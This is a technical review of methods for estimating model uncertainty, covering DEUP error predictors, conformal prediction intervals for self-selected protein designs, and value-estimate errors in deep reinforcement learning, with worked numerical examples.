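The researchers designed the one-dimensional function to have many local maxima, and random search beat expected improvement with a Gaussian process there. On such a function, almost any change that makes a learner explore more will help, whether or not its uncertainty estimates are accurate. A Gaussian process with all its standard deviations multiplied by a constant would have been a useful comparison.

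The next test used the Ackley function in ten dimensions, with 20 starting points and three runs. DEUP consistently reached the maximum, while expected improvement with a plain Gaussian process got stuck. The researchers also added DEUP to TuRBO, an optimiser that fits several local Gaussian processes instead of a single global one. With a budget of 120 evaluations, the combination beat ordinary TuRBO, especially in higher dimensions.

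The Ackley version is much closer to recalibration than to the original idea. The main model is a Gaussian process, and its variance is the error predictor's only input, so any two inputs with the same variance get the same estimated error, even if the model is badly wrong at only one of them. If the estimated error rises with the variance, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty stays the same, and only the weight of uncertainty relative to predicted outcomes changes. The result therefore supports rescaling, as Deshpande and Kuleshov's result on the two-dimensional Ackley function did, but does not show that DEUP finds errors that the variance misses. When Lahlou and colleagues also gave the error predictor the input itself, it overfitted and the optimiser did worse.

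Training on logarithms also makes the error estimates too low. A network trained with squared loss on log errors learns the average logarithm, and exponentiating that gives a value below the average error. If the errors at inputs with the same features are normally distributed around zero, the result is 28% of the true mean squared error. Without a correction, expected improvement would explore less than it should.

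CartPole is a reinforcement learning task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent's value network estimates the future reward of each action. DEUP predicts the network's error and adds it to these values as a bonus for exploration. Over five runs, regret fell faster with DEUP than with ε-greedy exploration, dropout or an ensemble-based agent. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

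The CartPole errors are not out-of-sample in the way that errors in the loop above are. The value network trains on batches drawn from a store of 10,000 past transitions, so a transition can be drawn more than once. In the published algorithm, the error network trains on the same batch, just after the value network has updated on it. Lahlou and colleagues reply that the data are normally out-of-sample because the value network's targets keep changing. This is partly right, since an old transition can get a new target. But the value network may already have trained on that state and action, in which case its error there will usually be smaller than in a state it has never trained on.

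The error network's only input was the log density of the states, so equally common states got the same bonus for a given action. The bonus therefore resembled a reward for visiting rare states, which might explain much of its success.

### Results on drug pairs and unfamiliar images

Two further experiments compare predicted errors with actual ones. In the first, the task is to predict how strongly pairs of cancer drugs reinforce or weaken each other's effect, using 1,385 pairs tested on one line of cancer cells. Here DEUP was a single network with one output for the prediction and another for the error in that prediction. Half of the training data trained both outputs, and the other half trained only the error output. The table shows averages over three runs. DUE is a method that puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

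| Method | Correlation with actual errors | Coverage of 68% intervals | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

DEUP did much better than the others but was still very overconfident, since its 68% intervals missed the true value almost two-thirds of the time. If the errors were normal and each method's standard deviations were too small by a constant factor, DEUP's would have to be about twice as large, and the ensemble's about seven times as large, for the intervals to have 68% coverage.

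The second experiment used networks trained on CIFAR-10, photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and tested them on SVHN, photographs of house numbers. None of the classes is correct for a house number, so the network should give each a probability of zero. The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on the SVHN images. This is 1 if the images fall in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In three runs with an 18-layer network, DEUP reached 0.426 and an ensemble of five networks reached 0.381. With a 50-layer network, the figures were 0.465 and 0.401.

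DEUP created its error data by training the main network five times, each time on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and recording the errors on the two missing classes. The error predictor thus learned what the features look like when an input is unlike the network's training data. DEUP used no outside images, but the other methods had no comparable training, which may explain part of DEUP's advantage.

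The researchers also trained the error predictor with different features:

| Features | 18-layer network | 50-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Density, variance and seen-or-unseen bit | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density and bit | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Variance and bit | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Image only | 0.352 | 0.376 |

Without an error predictor, the variance alone has a rank correlation of 0.378 with the loss of the 18-layer network, and the density alone has one of 0.305. Learning how to combine them therefore adds about 0.05. The bit is the same for every SVHN image, so it cannot distinguish one from another. Its benefit must come from training, where it separates the network's errors on images it had already been trained on from its errors on new images.

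The paper reports two figures inconsistently. The figure for the image alone is 0.366 in the text but 0.352 in the table. The main results list 0.426 for density and variance, but in the feature comparison 0.426 is the figure with the bit included, and the figure without it is 0.419. The training details include the bit, so the 0.426 in the main results probably does too. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the feature sets.

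Including the image among the features made the estimates worse, but including the input helped in the one-dimensional optimisation test. The best features therefore depend on the task, and a learner with few labels has little data for choosing them.

### Errors recorded only where the rule went

The drug and image experiments test DEUP's accuracy on data that no acquisition rule had chosen. The optimisation and CartPole experiments involve self-selection, but they measure how well the learner performed and do not directly test its error estimates.

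In the active learning loop, the error predictor learns only from points that the acquisition rule picked. This would do no harm if its features captured everything that affects both the choice of a point and its error, but they omit the main model's predicted outcome, and expected improvement favours inputs where that prediction is high.

Suppose several inputs have the same variance and a true outcome of 0, and the model's errors at them are independent and normal with a mean squared error of 1. If the learner queries the input with the highest prediction, the optimiser's curse raises the mean squared error at that input to 1.28 with three candidates and 2.71 with ten. An error predictor trained on many records from the ten-candidate case will learn 2.71 for that variance. This estimate is correct for the next query if the learner chooses it in the same way, but nearly three times too high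 for an input picked at random.

The error predictor can keep underestimating uncertainty in regions that the selection rule avoids. If it overestimates uncertainty in a region, the rule is likely to select an example there, and the small error observed will correct the estimate. But if it underestimates uncertainty in a region where the predicted outcomes are also poor, the rule selects no examples there and the estimate remains too low. Similarly, when a bandit algorithm abandons an arm after an unlucky start, its estimate of the arm's average reward stays too low.

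The density feature offers some protection. If the model made large errors at other inputs with few neighbours, the error predictor can predict large errors in any sparsely sampled region, including one that the learner has never visited. This works only if density and error have the same relationship everywhere. A smooth function with a single narrow peak would not have this relationship, because errors would be small in sparse regions away from the peak.

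If the learner picked its initial points at random, the records from those points are free of this selection. The one-dimensional test had 24 such records, and 50 further queries would add 50 selected ones. A learner could keep collecting unselected records by making some queries at random. If its selection rule were randomised, it could also weight the other records by their selection probabilities. Each random query would use a trial that could have gone to a promising input.

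### An objection to learning uncertainty from a loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, criticise a related group of methods that train a classifier to output a distribution over class probabilities. This distribution should be wide when the model has little evidence about those probabilities and narrow when it has a lot. For a coin, it might range from a 50% to a 90% chance of heads. The training data contain only the results of flips, not the true probability of heads, so these methods average an ordinary loss over the distribution.

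That average penalises any expression of doubt. A firm prediction of a 70% chance of heads has a squared error of 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. An even split between 50% and 90% has an average squared error of (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13 for heads and (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53 for tails. The split's error is 0.04 higher either way, which is exactly its variance. A model that minimises this loss will therefore express complete certainty about the chance of heads, whether it was trained on ten tosses or ten thousand. Bengs and colleagues prove this for all convex losses, which include the squared error and the negative logarithm.

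The usual remedy is a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small the model still claims complete certainty, and if it is too large some uncertainty remains however much data arrive. Their theorems leave open whether a value in between could work. In their simulations of a fair coin, λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses gave the same uncertainty as λ = 10 with 10,000 tosses (6.53 on a scale from 0 to 9.97), so the user's choice of λ can matter as much as the amount of data. (The simulated uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, although under the paper's definition, which applies the penalty to every toss, it should not. The figures fit a single penalty for the whole dataset.)

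Lahlou and colleagues summarise the objection as a claim that a second-order predictor trained only on inputs gives poor uncertainty estimates, and they reply that DEUP also takes the dataset into account. A stronger reply is that the theorems do not cover DEUP. The expected loss of a fixed model at an input is a real quantity, and held-out labels provide noisy observations of it. An error predictor trained to minimise squared error therefore does best by predicting the correct value. Bengs and colleagues themselves describe excess-loss prediction separately from the methods they analyse.

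Part of their argument still applies. They trace the failure to a loss function that compares each prediction with a single observation, without any information about how much the model has already learned. An error predictor that receives only the input lacks the same information, which is why it learned 4.52 in the earlier example. Density and variance supply some of this information, but they do not help distinguish an excess risk of 4 from a noise variance of 4. DEUP still needs repeated outcomes or outside knowledge to do that.

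### Choosing labels by the true excess risk

Even a perfect estimate of excess risk might be a poor guide to which examples to label. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, using image datasets in which several people had labelled every image. They treated the spread of each image's labels as the true distribution, calculated the current model's excess risk on every candidate image, and used it as the acquisition score. (They call excess risk "regret", which here has nothing to do with lost reward.) They did not test DEUP, but a perfect version of it would produce the same score.

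One set of experiments used seven image datasets of subjects such as plankton and trees. In most of them, the learner started with 500 labelled images and added the 500 highest-scoring ones in each of eight rounds. The researchers ran each experiment three times and averaged the test accuracy over the rounds. When each image came with one label, selecting by the true excess risk did worse than random selection in all three runs on six of the seven datasets. The two methods were within 3% of each other on every dataset when each image came with the full distribution of its annotators' labels. Standard scores computed from the same network, such as the entropy of its predictions, beat the true excess risk in 79 of 81 comparisons.

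With one label per image, selecting by the true excess risk had overtaken random selection by the last round on five of the seven datasets, which the average over rounds does not show. On the Turkey dataset, for example, its average accuracy was lower than that of random selection (0.809 against 0.817), but its final accuracy was higher (0.855 against 0.829). It therefore did worse mainly in the early rounds, perhaps because a weak model cannot yet learn much from the images it gets most wrong.

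The results were better on APPA-REAL, a dataset for estimating apparent age from faces. The researchers trained fourteen types of model on the full distribution of annotators' guesses. The true excess risk beat random selection for all fourteen, but one of the model's own uncertainty estimates did even better for ten of them. With an ensemble, the average error was 6.32 years under random selection, 6.12 under the true excess risk and 6.09 under the ensemble's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty. When the models were trained on one label per face instead, the true excess risk beat the model's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen.

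Paplhám and colleagues explain that a label's value depends on how much it improves the retrained model across the whole population, whereas excess risk describes the current model at a single input. Suppose one image has an excess risk of 9 and represents 0.1% of the population, while another has an excess risk of 1 and resembles 20%. If a label removed the excess risk for all similar images, labelling the first would lower the population average by 0.009 and labelling the second would lower it by 0.2. Entropy and excess risk also rank images differently, because entropy is high where the network is undecided and excess risk is highest where the network is confidently wrong.

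When Paplhám and colleagues compared the true quantities, they obtained a result similar to the one in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, where choosing images by exact epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing them by total uncertainty, although the findings above seem to conflict with it. With one label per image, choosing images by true excess risk gave a higher average accuracy than choosing them by true total error on all seven datasets. Removing the noise from the score helped, but not enough to match the standard scores.

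The study also shows that a method's success in one task is a poor predictor of its accuracy in another. The researchers ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 by how well each identified images with high excess risk, and again by how well each chose training labels. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18. The ranking by excess risk was also nearly unrelated to the ranking by how well each method recognised images from other datasets. The tie between DEUP and the five-network ensemble at recognising images from SVHN is therefore weak evidence about how well either estimates excess risk.

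A better error predictor may therefore do little to improve a classifier's accuracy unless the acquisition rule also accounts for how many other inputs a label would help the model classify. In sequential optimisation, the possible error at the queried input matters directly, because the aim of the query is to find an unusually good outcome there. Expected improvement uses this local uncertainty, so the image-labelling results are weaker evidence against using DEUP for optimisation.

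## Prediction intervals for designed proteins

An error predictor such as DEUP estimates how wrong a model is likely to be, without guaranteeing that the estimate is right. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on labelled examples to build a prediction interval with guaranteed average coverage, even if the model is poor. The standard version requires exchangeable data, which a learner that chooses its own inputs does not have. Researchers first adapted conformal prediction to self-selected inputs in work on protein design.

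A protein engineer starts with protein sequences and their measured fitness, meaning a useful property such as brightness. She trains a regression model on them and uses it to propose a new sequence with a higher predicted fitness than any measured. Making and testing the sequence is expensive, so she wants to know how far to trust the prediction. A search for high predictions tends to find sequences whose fitness the model overestimates, often where measurements are scarce. This is called the optimiser's curse.

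### Nine residuals and a new design

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the engineer trains the model on some of her labelled examples and keeps the rest for calibration. For each calibration example, she records the residual, the absolute difference between the measured and predicted fitness. Suppose she has nine calibration examples, with residuals of 1 to 9, and wants 80% coverage for a tenth example.

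If all ten examples are exchangeable, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, so the 80% interval is the model's prediction plus or minus 8. This argument does not require normally distributed errors or a correct model. A worse model would have larger residuals and get a wider interval.

A design algorithm that favours some sequences breaks exchangeability, so each example needs an importance weight that compares the design algorithm with the process that produced the calibration data. The new design also gets a weight, and the method treats its residual as infinite because it is unknown. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the general rule that the half-width is the smallest residual at which the accumulated share of the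 weight reaches the target coverage.

| Weight on each of residuals 1–6 | Weight on each of residuals 7–9 | Weight on the new design | Share of weight up to 8 | Share of weight up to 9 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 58% | 75% | Infinite |

In the second row, the design algorithm favours sequences that the model predicts badly, so the interval widens. In the third row, the algorithm is three times as likely to propose the new sequence as the original process was to produce it. The new design then has a quarter of the total weight. This exceeds the 20% miss rate the engineer accepts, so no finite interval is wide enough. With these nine examples, the interval becomes infinite once the new design's weight exceeds 2.25.

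An infinite interval means that the calibration examples are too few, or too unlike the design, to support an 80% guarantee. The prediction may still be accurate. A Gaussian process with too long a length scale can give narrow intervals for such designs. More calibration data would help. With 1,000 examples and an average weight of 1, the limit rises from 2.25 to 250. But no amount of data from the original process will give a finite interval for a sequence that process could never have produced, for instance because it never placed a certain amino acid at a certain position.

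### When the labels determine the test distribution

Data splitting works because the calibration examples are not used in training. Fixing the model also fixes the distribution of designs, and the calibration examples are independent of that distribution, so this is ordinary covariate shift. However, the model cannot be trained on the calibration labels, which is a serious loss if the engineer has only a hundred labels in total.

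*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses every label both to train the model and to calibrate its prediction intervals. The method is valid under feedback covariate shift, the paper's term for settings where the training data, labels included, determine the distribution of the test input. The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution.

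Their method, called full conformal prediction, tries out possible labels for the new design one at a time. For each candidate label y, it adds the design to the data as if y were its measured fitness. It then computes every example's residual from a model trained on all the others, and keeps y in the interval if the design's residual is not too large compared with the rest. The weight of training example i is proportional to

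p(x(i) | design algorithm trained on all the other examples, including the new design with label y) / p(x(i) | original process).

The weights therefore change with each candidate label. In an invented example, the original process produces variants A and B equally often. A design program has a 90% chance of proposing the variant with the higher average measured brightness and a 10% chance of proposing the other. The training data contain brightness measurements of 1 and 2 for A and 3 for B. The program proposes B.

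| Example | Weight if the new measurement is 3 | Weight if the new measurement is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, measured at 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| A, measured at 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, measured at 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B, the new design | 1.8 | 1.8 |

We calculate the first weight in the right-hand column by leaving out the measurement of 1. The remaining measurements are 2 for A, and 3 and 0 for B, so B's average is 1.5. Trained on these, the program would have proposed A with probability 90%, so the weight is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the new measurement is 3 instead of 0, B's average is 3, the program would have proposed A with probability 10%, and the weight is 0.2. The weights measure how likely each of the four examples is to have been the designed one, given that the other three were the training data.

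The correction for ordinary covariate shift would use the left-hand column for every candidate label, because it treats the program's preference for B as fixed. The two methods differ most when a single label can change what the program proposes.

Full conformal prediction can require fitting many models. With 384 training examples and 111 candidate labels, it requires 385 × 111 = 42,735 fits. For ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and for Gaussian processes with fixed settings, each prediction is a linear function of the candidate label, so 385 fits are enough.

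### Brighter proteins from a few hundred measurements

Fannjiang and colleagues needed designs whose true fitness was known, so they used a library that another team had measured. Two fluorescent parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and the library contains all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of those differences, with measurements of red and blue brightness for each.

In each trial, the researchers drew 96, 192 or 384 variants at random and fitted a ridge regression to the 13 positions and their pairwise interactions. They then drew one designed variant from the library with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). The design strength λ was 0, 2, 4 or 6. At 0, every variant is equally likely to be drawn. A variant with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 7 times as likely to be drawn as one at 0.5 if λ is 2, and about 400 times as likely if λ is 6. The researchers set the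 target coverage at 90% and ran 2,000 trials for each combination of training size and design strength.

For blue brightness, coverage stayed close to the target and was highest, at 92.4%, with 96 training examples and λ = 6. The intervals became narrower with more training data and wider with stronger design. With λ = 4 and 96 examples, and with λ = 6 and 96 or 192 examples, many intervals contained the library's entire range of brightness, from 0.09 to 1.61, so they gave the engineer no new information despite having the guaranteed coverage.

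Strong design also yields brighter proteins. Most randomly drawn variants had a brightness below 0.5, while many designed with λ of 4 or more reached about 1.5. With 96 measurements, an engineer could therefore find bright variants but often could not get a useful prediction interval for their brightness before measuring them.

The researchers also tried the weights for ordinary covariate shift, which have no guarantee in this setting. These often gave wider intervals with more coverage than necessary. The difference shrank with more training data and weaker design, because a single label then had less influence on the proposals. In those conditions, the ordinary weights can therefore serve as an approximation that takes less computation.

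Predicted fitness and interval width both increased with λ. With 384 training examples, the intervals widened much faster for red brightness than for blue. The researchers counted how often the interval's lower bound exceeded the true brightness of mKate2, one of the parent proteins. For blue, this became more frequent all the way to λ = 6, but for red it became less frequent beyond λ = 2, even though the average prediction kept rising.

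A second experiment applied data splitting to a much larger dataset on the protein shell of adeno-associated viruses, which can carry genes into cells for gene therapy. The researchers trained a neural network on about 7.6 million labelled sequences and used 10,000 others for calibration in each of 500 trials. Coverage was very close to 90% at every design strength λ from 1 to 7. Almost no designs received an infinite interval up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used the same data to predict a full probability distribution for each design instead of an interval, and found that weighting gave well-calibrated distributions too.

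### Conformal intervals inside an optimiser

Engineers usually run more than one round, and an optimiser may run hundreds. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) builds conformal prediction into the acquisition rule of Bayesian optimisation. The method changes the surrogate's predicted distribution at each input so that the conformal interval has a total probability of 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user accepts. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Smaller values direct the search towards inputs for which the past data can support an interval with the required coverage.

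The importance weights depend on which inputs the acquisition rule is likely to choose, but the rule also depends on the weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore start with equal weights and sample likely queries from the rule. They then train a classifier to distinguish these queries from the existing inputs, and convert its probabilities into new weights. They repeat these steps, updating the rule and the weights together.

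They tested the method on two artificial functions of 20 variables, with starting data from only one part of the space. The ordinary surrogate's intervals had reasonable coverage on randomly held-out data, but their coverage at the inputs the optimiser queried varied widely. The conformal intervals' coverage stayed close to the target on both. The target was 1 − 1/√n after n observations, which is only 65% after 8 and 90% after 100. With the conformal intervals, the optimiser found solutions about as good as those of the standard methods.

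No theorem supports these coverage results after the first round. The available guarantee required the existing data to be independent draws from one distribution. The starting data may meet this condition, but the full dataset does not once the optimiser adds its own queries. Stanton and colleagues acknowledged this gap.

### Counting the possible orders

Prinster and colleagues closed the gap in 2024. They define multistep feedback covariate shift as a sequence that starts with n independent examples, and then the distribution of each new input can depend on all earlier inputs and labels.

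Their weights extend the reasoning in the example with variants A and B. Take the full set of examples, including the new design with a candidate label, and ignore the order in which they arrived. For each possible order, calculate the probability that the learner would have collected them in that order. An example's weight is then

(total probability of the orders in which it comes last) / (total probability of all orders).

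This formula holds for any joint distribution that has a probability density, so in theory conformal intervals with guaranteed coverage exist for all of them. With exchangeable data, every order is equally likely, so all the weights are equal. Under multistep feedback covariate shift, the relation between input and label stays fixed, so the probabilities of the labels given the inputs are the same in every order and cancel. The analyst then needs only the probabilities with which the learner chose its inputs.

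The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of examples, so 32 starting examples and five later ones have 37! orders, or about 10⁴³. Because the order of the starting examples does not matter, the calculation needs only 37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 terms, or about 52 million. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using the selection probabilities from only the last few rounds. Using two rounds leaves 37 × 36 = 1,332 terms. The theorem covers the exact weights but not this approximation.

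They tested the approximation on the same fluorescence library, with 32 starting examples, a design strength of 8 and 1,000 runs. The approximation kept coverage above the target in all five design rounds for both colours when it used the last two rounds. The one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below the target in rounds 2 to 4, though the multistep intervals were wider in those rounds. With a neural network and ten rounds, the approximation needed three or four rounds of selection probabilities to maintain coverage, and it sometimes produced infinite intervals. Limiting how strongly the learner could favour particular inputs kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

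They also ran an active learning test in which a Gaussian process favoured inputs with high uncertainty. When the method used selection probabilities from the last three rounds, it maintained its target coverage over 70 queries on every dataset, and its intervals narrowed as data accumulated. Unweighted and one-step conformal prediction did not maintain the target coverage.

### Correcting after a miss

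Adaptive conformal methods do not need selection probabilities. They widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success. Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. In round t it builds an interval for a working miss rate a(t), then updates that rate:

a(t + 1) = a(t) + γ × (α − miss(t)),

where α is the target miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustments, and miss(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes offset one miss. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss.

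This rule brings the long-run share of misses to 10% for any data. It can also handle drift in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which the weighted methods assume is fixed. But reaching 10% can take many rounds. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of about 26% after 70 rounds, and it takes 10,000 rounds to limit the rate to 10.1%. In the 70-query active learning test, adaptive conformal inference also lost coverage.

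The guarantee also doesn't specify which rounds contain the misses. An optimiser could make nine safe queries near a familiar peak and one ambitious query elsewhere. If the intervals missed only the ambitious one, coverage would be 90%, but the engineer would have no reliable interval for the query that mattered most.

Adaptive methods must also observe the outcome after each prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) removes this requirement for a learner that, in each round, either makes a prediction or requests the label. Over T rounds, the expected shortfall in coverage and the share of rounds used for label requests both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3), so running a thousand times as many rounds reduces both by a factor of ten.

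### Average coverage and missing overlap

The weighted methods guarantee coverage for the next prediction only on average over repetitions of the whole process, including data collection, but an engineer has only one calibration set. With nine exchangeable residuals and the interval set at the eighth smallest, the average coverage is 80%, but coverage is below 80% for 44% of possible calibration sets and below 60% for 7%.

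Pournaderi derives a stronger guarantee for data splitting, under which coverage is high enough for all but a small share of calibration sets. The interval must be wider, and uneven weights increase the data required. If the largest possible weight is 4 and the user wants at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration sets, one of his bounds requires about 1,100 calibration examples to give a useful interval at all. This is several times more than the largest training set in the fluorescence experiment. His other bounds can require fewer examples if large weights affect only a small part of the test population.

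Even with an ideal calibration set, coverage is an average over designs. Weighting corrects for how often the design algorithm proposes each kind of sequence, but it does not make the interval reliable for each kind separately.

Calculating the weights also requires selection probabilities. Protein engineers often know these probabilities, because they generate the original library by a known random process and sample designs from an explicit distribution. A standard optimiser that always picks the input with the highest score has no such distribution. Stanton and colleagues therefore treat its queries as random draws that favour high scores and estimate the weights, which introduces errors that the exact theorem does not cover.

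The last requirement is overlap with past data. For predicting the properties of small molecules when overlap is limited, *KMM-CP* (2026) excludes test molecules that are too unlike the past data and weights the rest. This made coverage more reliable, but users get no interval for the excluded molecules, which in a design problem may be the most novel ones. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) cites earlier work on drift, which found that conformal intervals for molecules lose their validity over time unless researchers update the calibration set with more recent data.

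### Choosing how far to go

Fannjiang and colleagues recommended using the intervals to choose a design strength. An engineer could compare the average prediction and interval width at several values of λ and pick an acceptable balance. But Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that this choice invalidates the coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds for a design algorithm fixed without reference to the intervals, and picking the best-looking of several algorithms reintroduces the optimiser's curse.

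In *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, Fannjiang and Park (2025) proposed a method for choosing among design algorithms. The engineer first sets a success requirement, such as a minimum share of designs above some fitness. The method then combines predictions for the designs with held-out measurements to forecast whether each algorithm's designs will meet the requirement. With high probability, it selects only algorithms that do, and it may select none. This guarantee requires known importance weights, although the researchers also tested estimated weights in simulated protein and RNA design tasks.

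*Conformal Policy Control* sets how far a new policy may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. It caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose the safe policy proposes four sequences equally often, and the new policy gives one of them 70% and the others 10% each. With β = 2, the cap lowers the favoured sequence's probability to 50%, and rescaling raises it to 62.5%. With β = 0.4, the cap is 10%, so all four sequences are equally likely again.

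The method starts with a small β and raises it in steps, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit. At each step, it estimates the new policy's risk from weighted past losses and assumes the worst possible loss for the next action. The resulting policy's expected loss is at most the user's limit plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration example would hardly change β. As in the earlier work, this bound holds for the exact weights, but the experiments used an approximation that treats all past policies as a single mixture.

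In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible without this control. Limits that still allowed somewhat more than 60% infeasible proposals led to slightly better solutions than no control, probably because the optimiser wasted fewer evaluations. In active learning on three datasets, the method kept the violation rate at the chosen 20%, and in some cases the model's final error was lower than without control.

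Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, replace the limit on average risk with one that the chosen policy should satisfy with high probability. They add a safety margin, estimated by resampling, to cover the worst underestimate of risk among all the candidate policies, so choosing the candidate that looks best does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

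Guo and colleagues also approximate the factorial weights differently. They build a table with one row per round and one column per example. Each entry is the probability that the round's policy gave to that example's action. The algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds to 1, and the last row gives the weights. This is fast but not exact. With two examples, if the first policy gave both a probability of 0.5 and the second gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the exact weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but the rescaled table gives 0.75 and 0.25. They report that the error was small in their tests.

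All the protein experiments described here are simulations. The fluorescence and virus-shell studies used real laboratory measurements, but the design algorithms could propose only sequences that someone had already measured. The sequence-design test of *Conformal Policy Control* used an artificial fitness function. The experiments therefore show how the intervals behave when the selection probabilities are available and the assay does not change, two conditions that a laboratory would have to check.

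## Value estimates and exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

A deep reinforcement learning agent computes part of each training target from its own current estimate of future rewards, whereas a protein engineer's model learns from laboratory measurements. As the agent learns, both the situations it encounters and its training targets change.

### Values, targets and replay

An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The action's value, Q(s, a), is the expected sum of that reward and all later ones, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. A value network is a neural network that estimates Q, and the simplest policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

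Temporal-difference learning trains this network without waiting for the end of an episode. In Double DQN, the algorithm behind many of the experiments below, the target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ × Q̄(s′, a*),

where a* is the action that the value network rates highest in s′. Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of the value network that the algorithm updates from time to time. Researchers call this use of a network's own estimates bootstrapping.

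The agent stores its transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on batches drawn from it. The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. With a high ratio, the agent learns more from each transition, but its network also trains many times on the earliest transitions before it has any others.

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three things that change during training even if the environment does not. The states the agent visits change, because a better policy reaches states further from the start. The true value of a state changes because it depends on what the agent does afterwards. Bootstrapped targets change with the estimates used to compute them, even under a fixed policy. The algorithm therefore has to recompute the targets of stored transitions each time it uses them.

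### What happens to an overestimate

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 5 or right for a reward of 3, and either move ends the episode. Its network correctly values left at 5 but overestimates right at 8. The agent goes right and receives 3. If each update moves the estimate halfway to the target, the estimate falls to 5.5 and, after another try, to 4.25. The agent now prefers left, so the remaining overestimate of 1.25 may never disappear, but it no longer affects the agent's choice.

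An underestimate is harder to correct than an overestimate, as when a greedy bandit algorithm abandons an arm. If the network had estimated the value of going left at 2 and of going right at 3, the agent would never go left without some exploration.

Now suppose the data are fixed and contain only moves to the left. Nothing lowers the estimate of 8 for moving right, and bootstrapping spreads it to earlier states. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the target for the preceding state is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, even if the data cover that state well.

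Bootstrapping can also make an error grow. For example, suppose a network with one parameter, w, gives state A the value w and state B the value 2w. A always leads to B, B ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. If w is 1 and γ is 0.99, the target for A is 1.98, so training on A raises w. Training on B, whose target is 0, lowers w about four times as strongly. The estimates therefore shrink to zero if B makes up more than about 20% of the training data and grow without limit if it makes up less. An agent that plays these episodes visits A and B equally often, so training on its own data corrects the error, while training on a fixed dataset with too few visits to B makes it grow.

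### Two agents, one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much an agent gains from generating its own data. They adapted a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision.

In the tandem experiment, an active agent played an Atari game and learned in the usual way. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. It played only during evaluations and never learned from those games. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and the researchers evaluated both agents after every million.

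Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally scored far below their active partners, although the data were good enough for the partners to learn from. The gap also appeared with other agents and on simpler tasks. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active agent favoured and were less closely related for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

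Bootstrapping was not the main cause of the passive agent's failure. Training the passive network on targets computed by the active one eliminated the overestimation, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Extra updates on the same data made it worse, so too little training was not the cause either.

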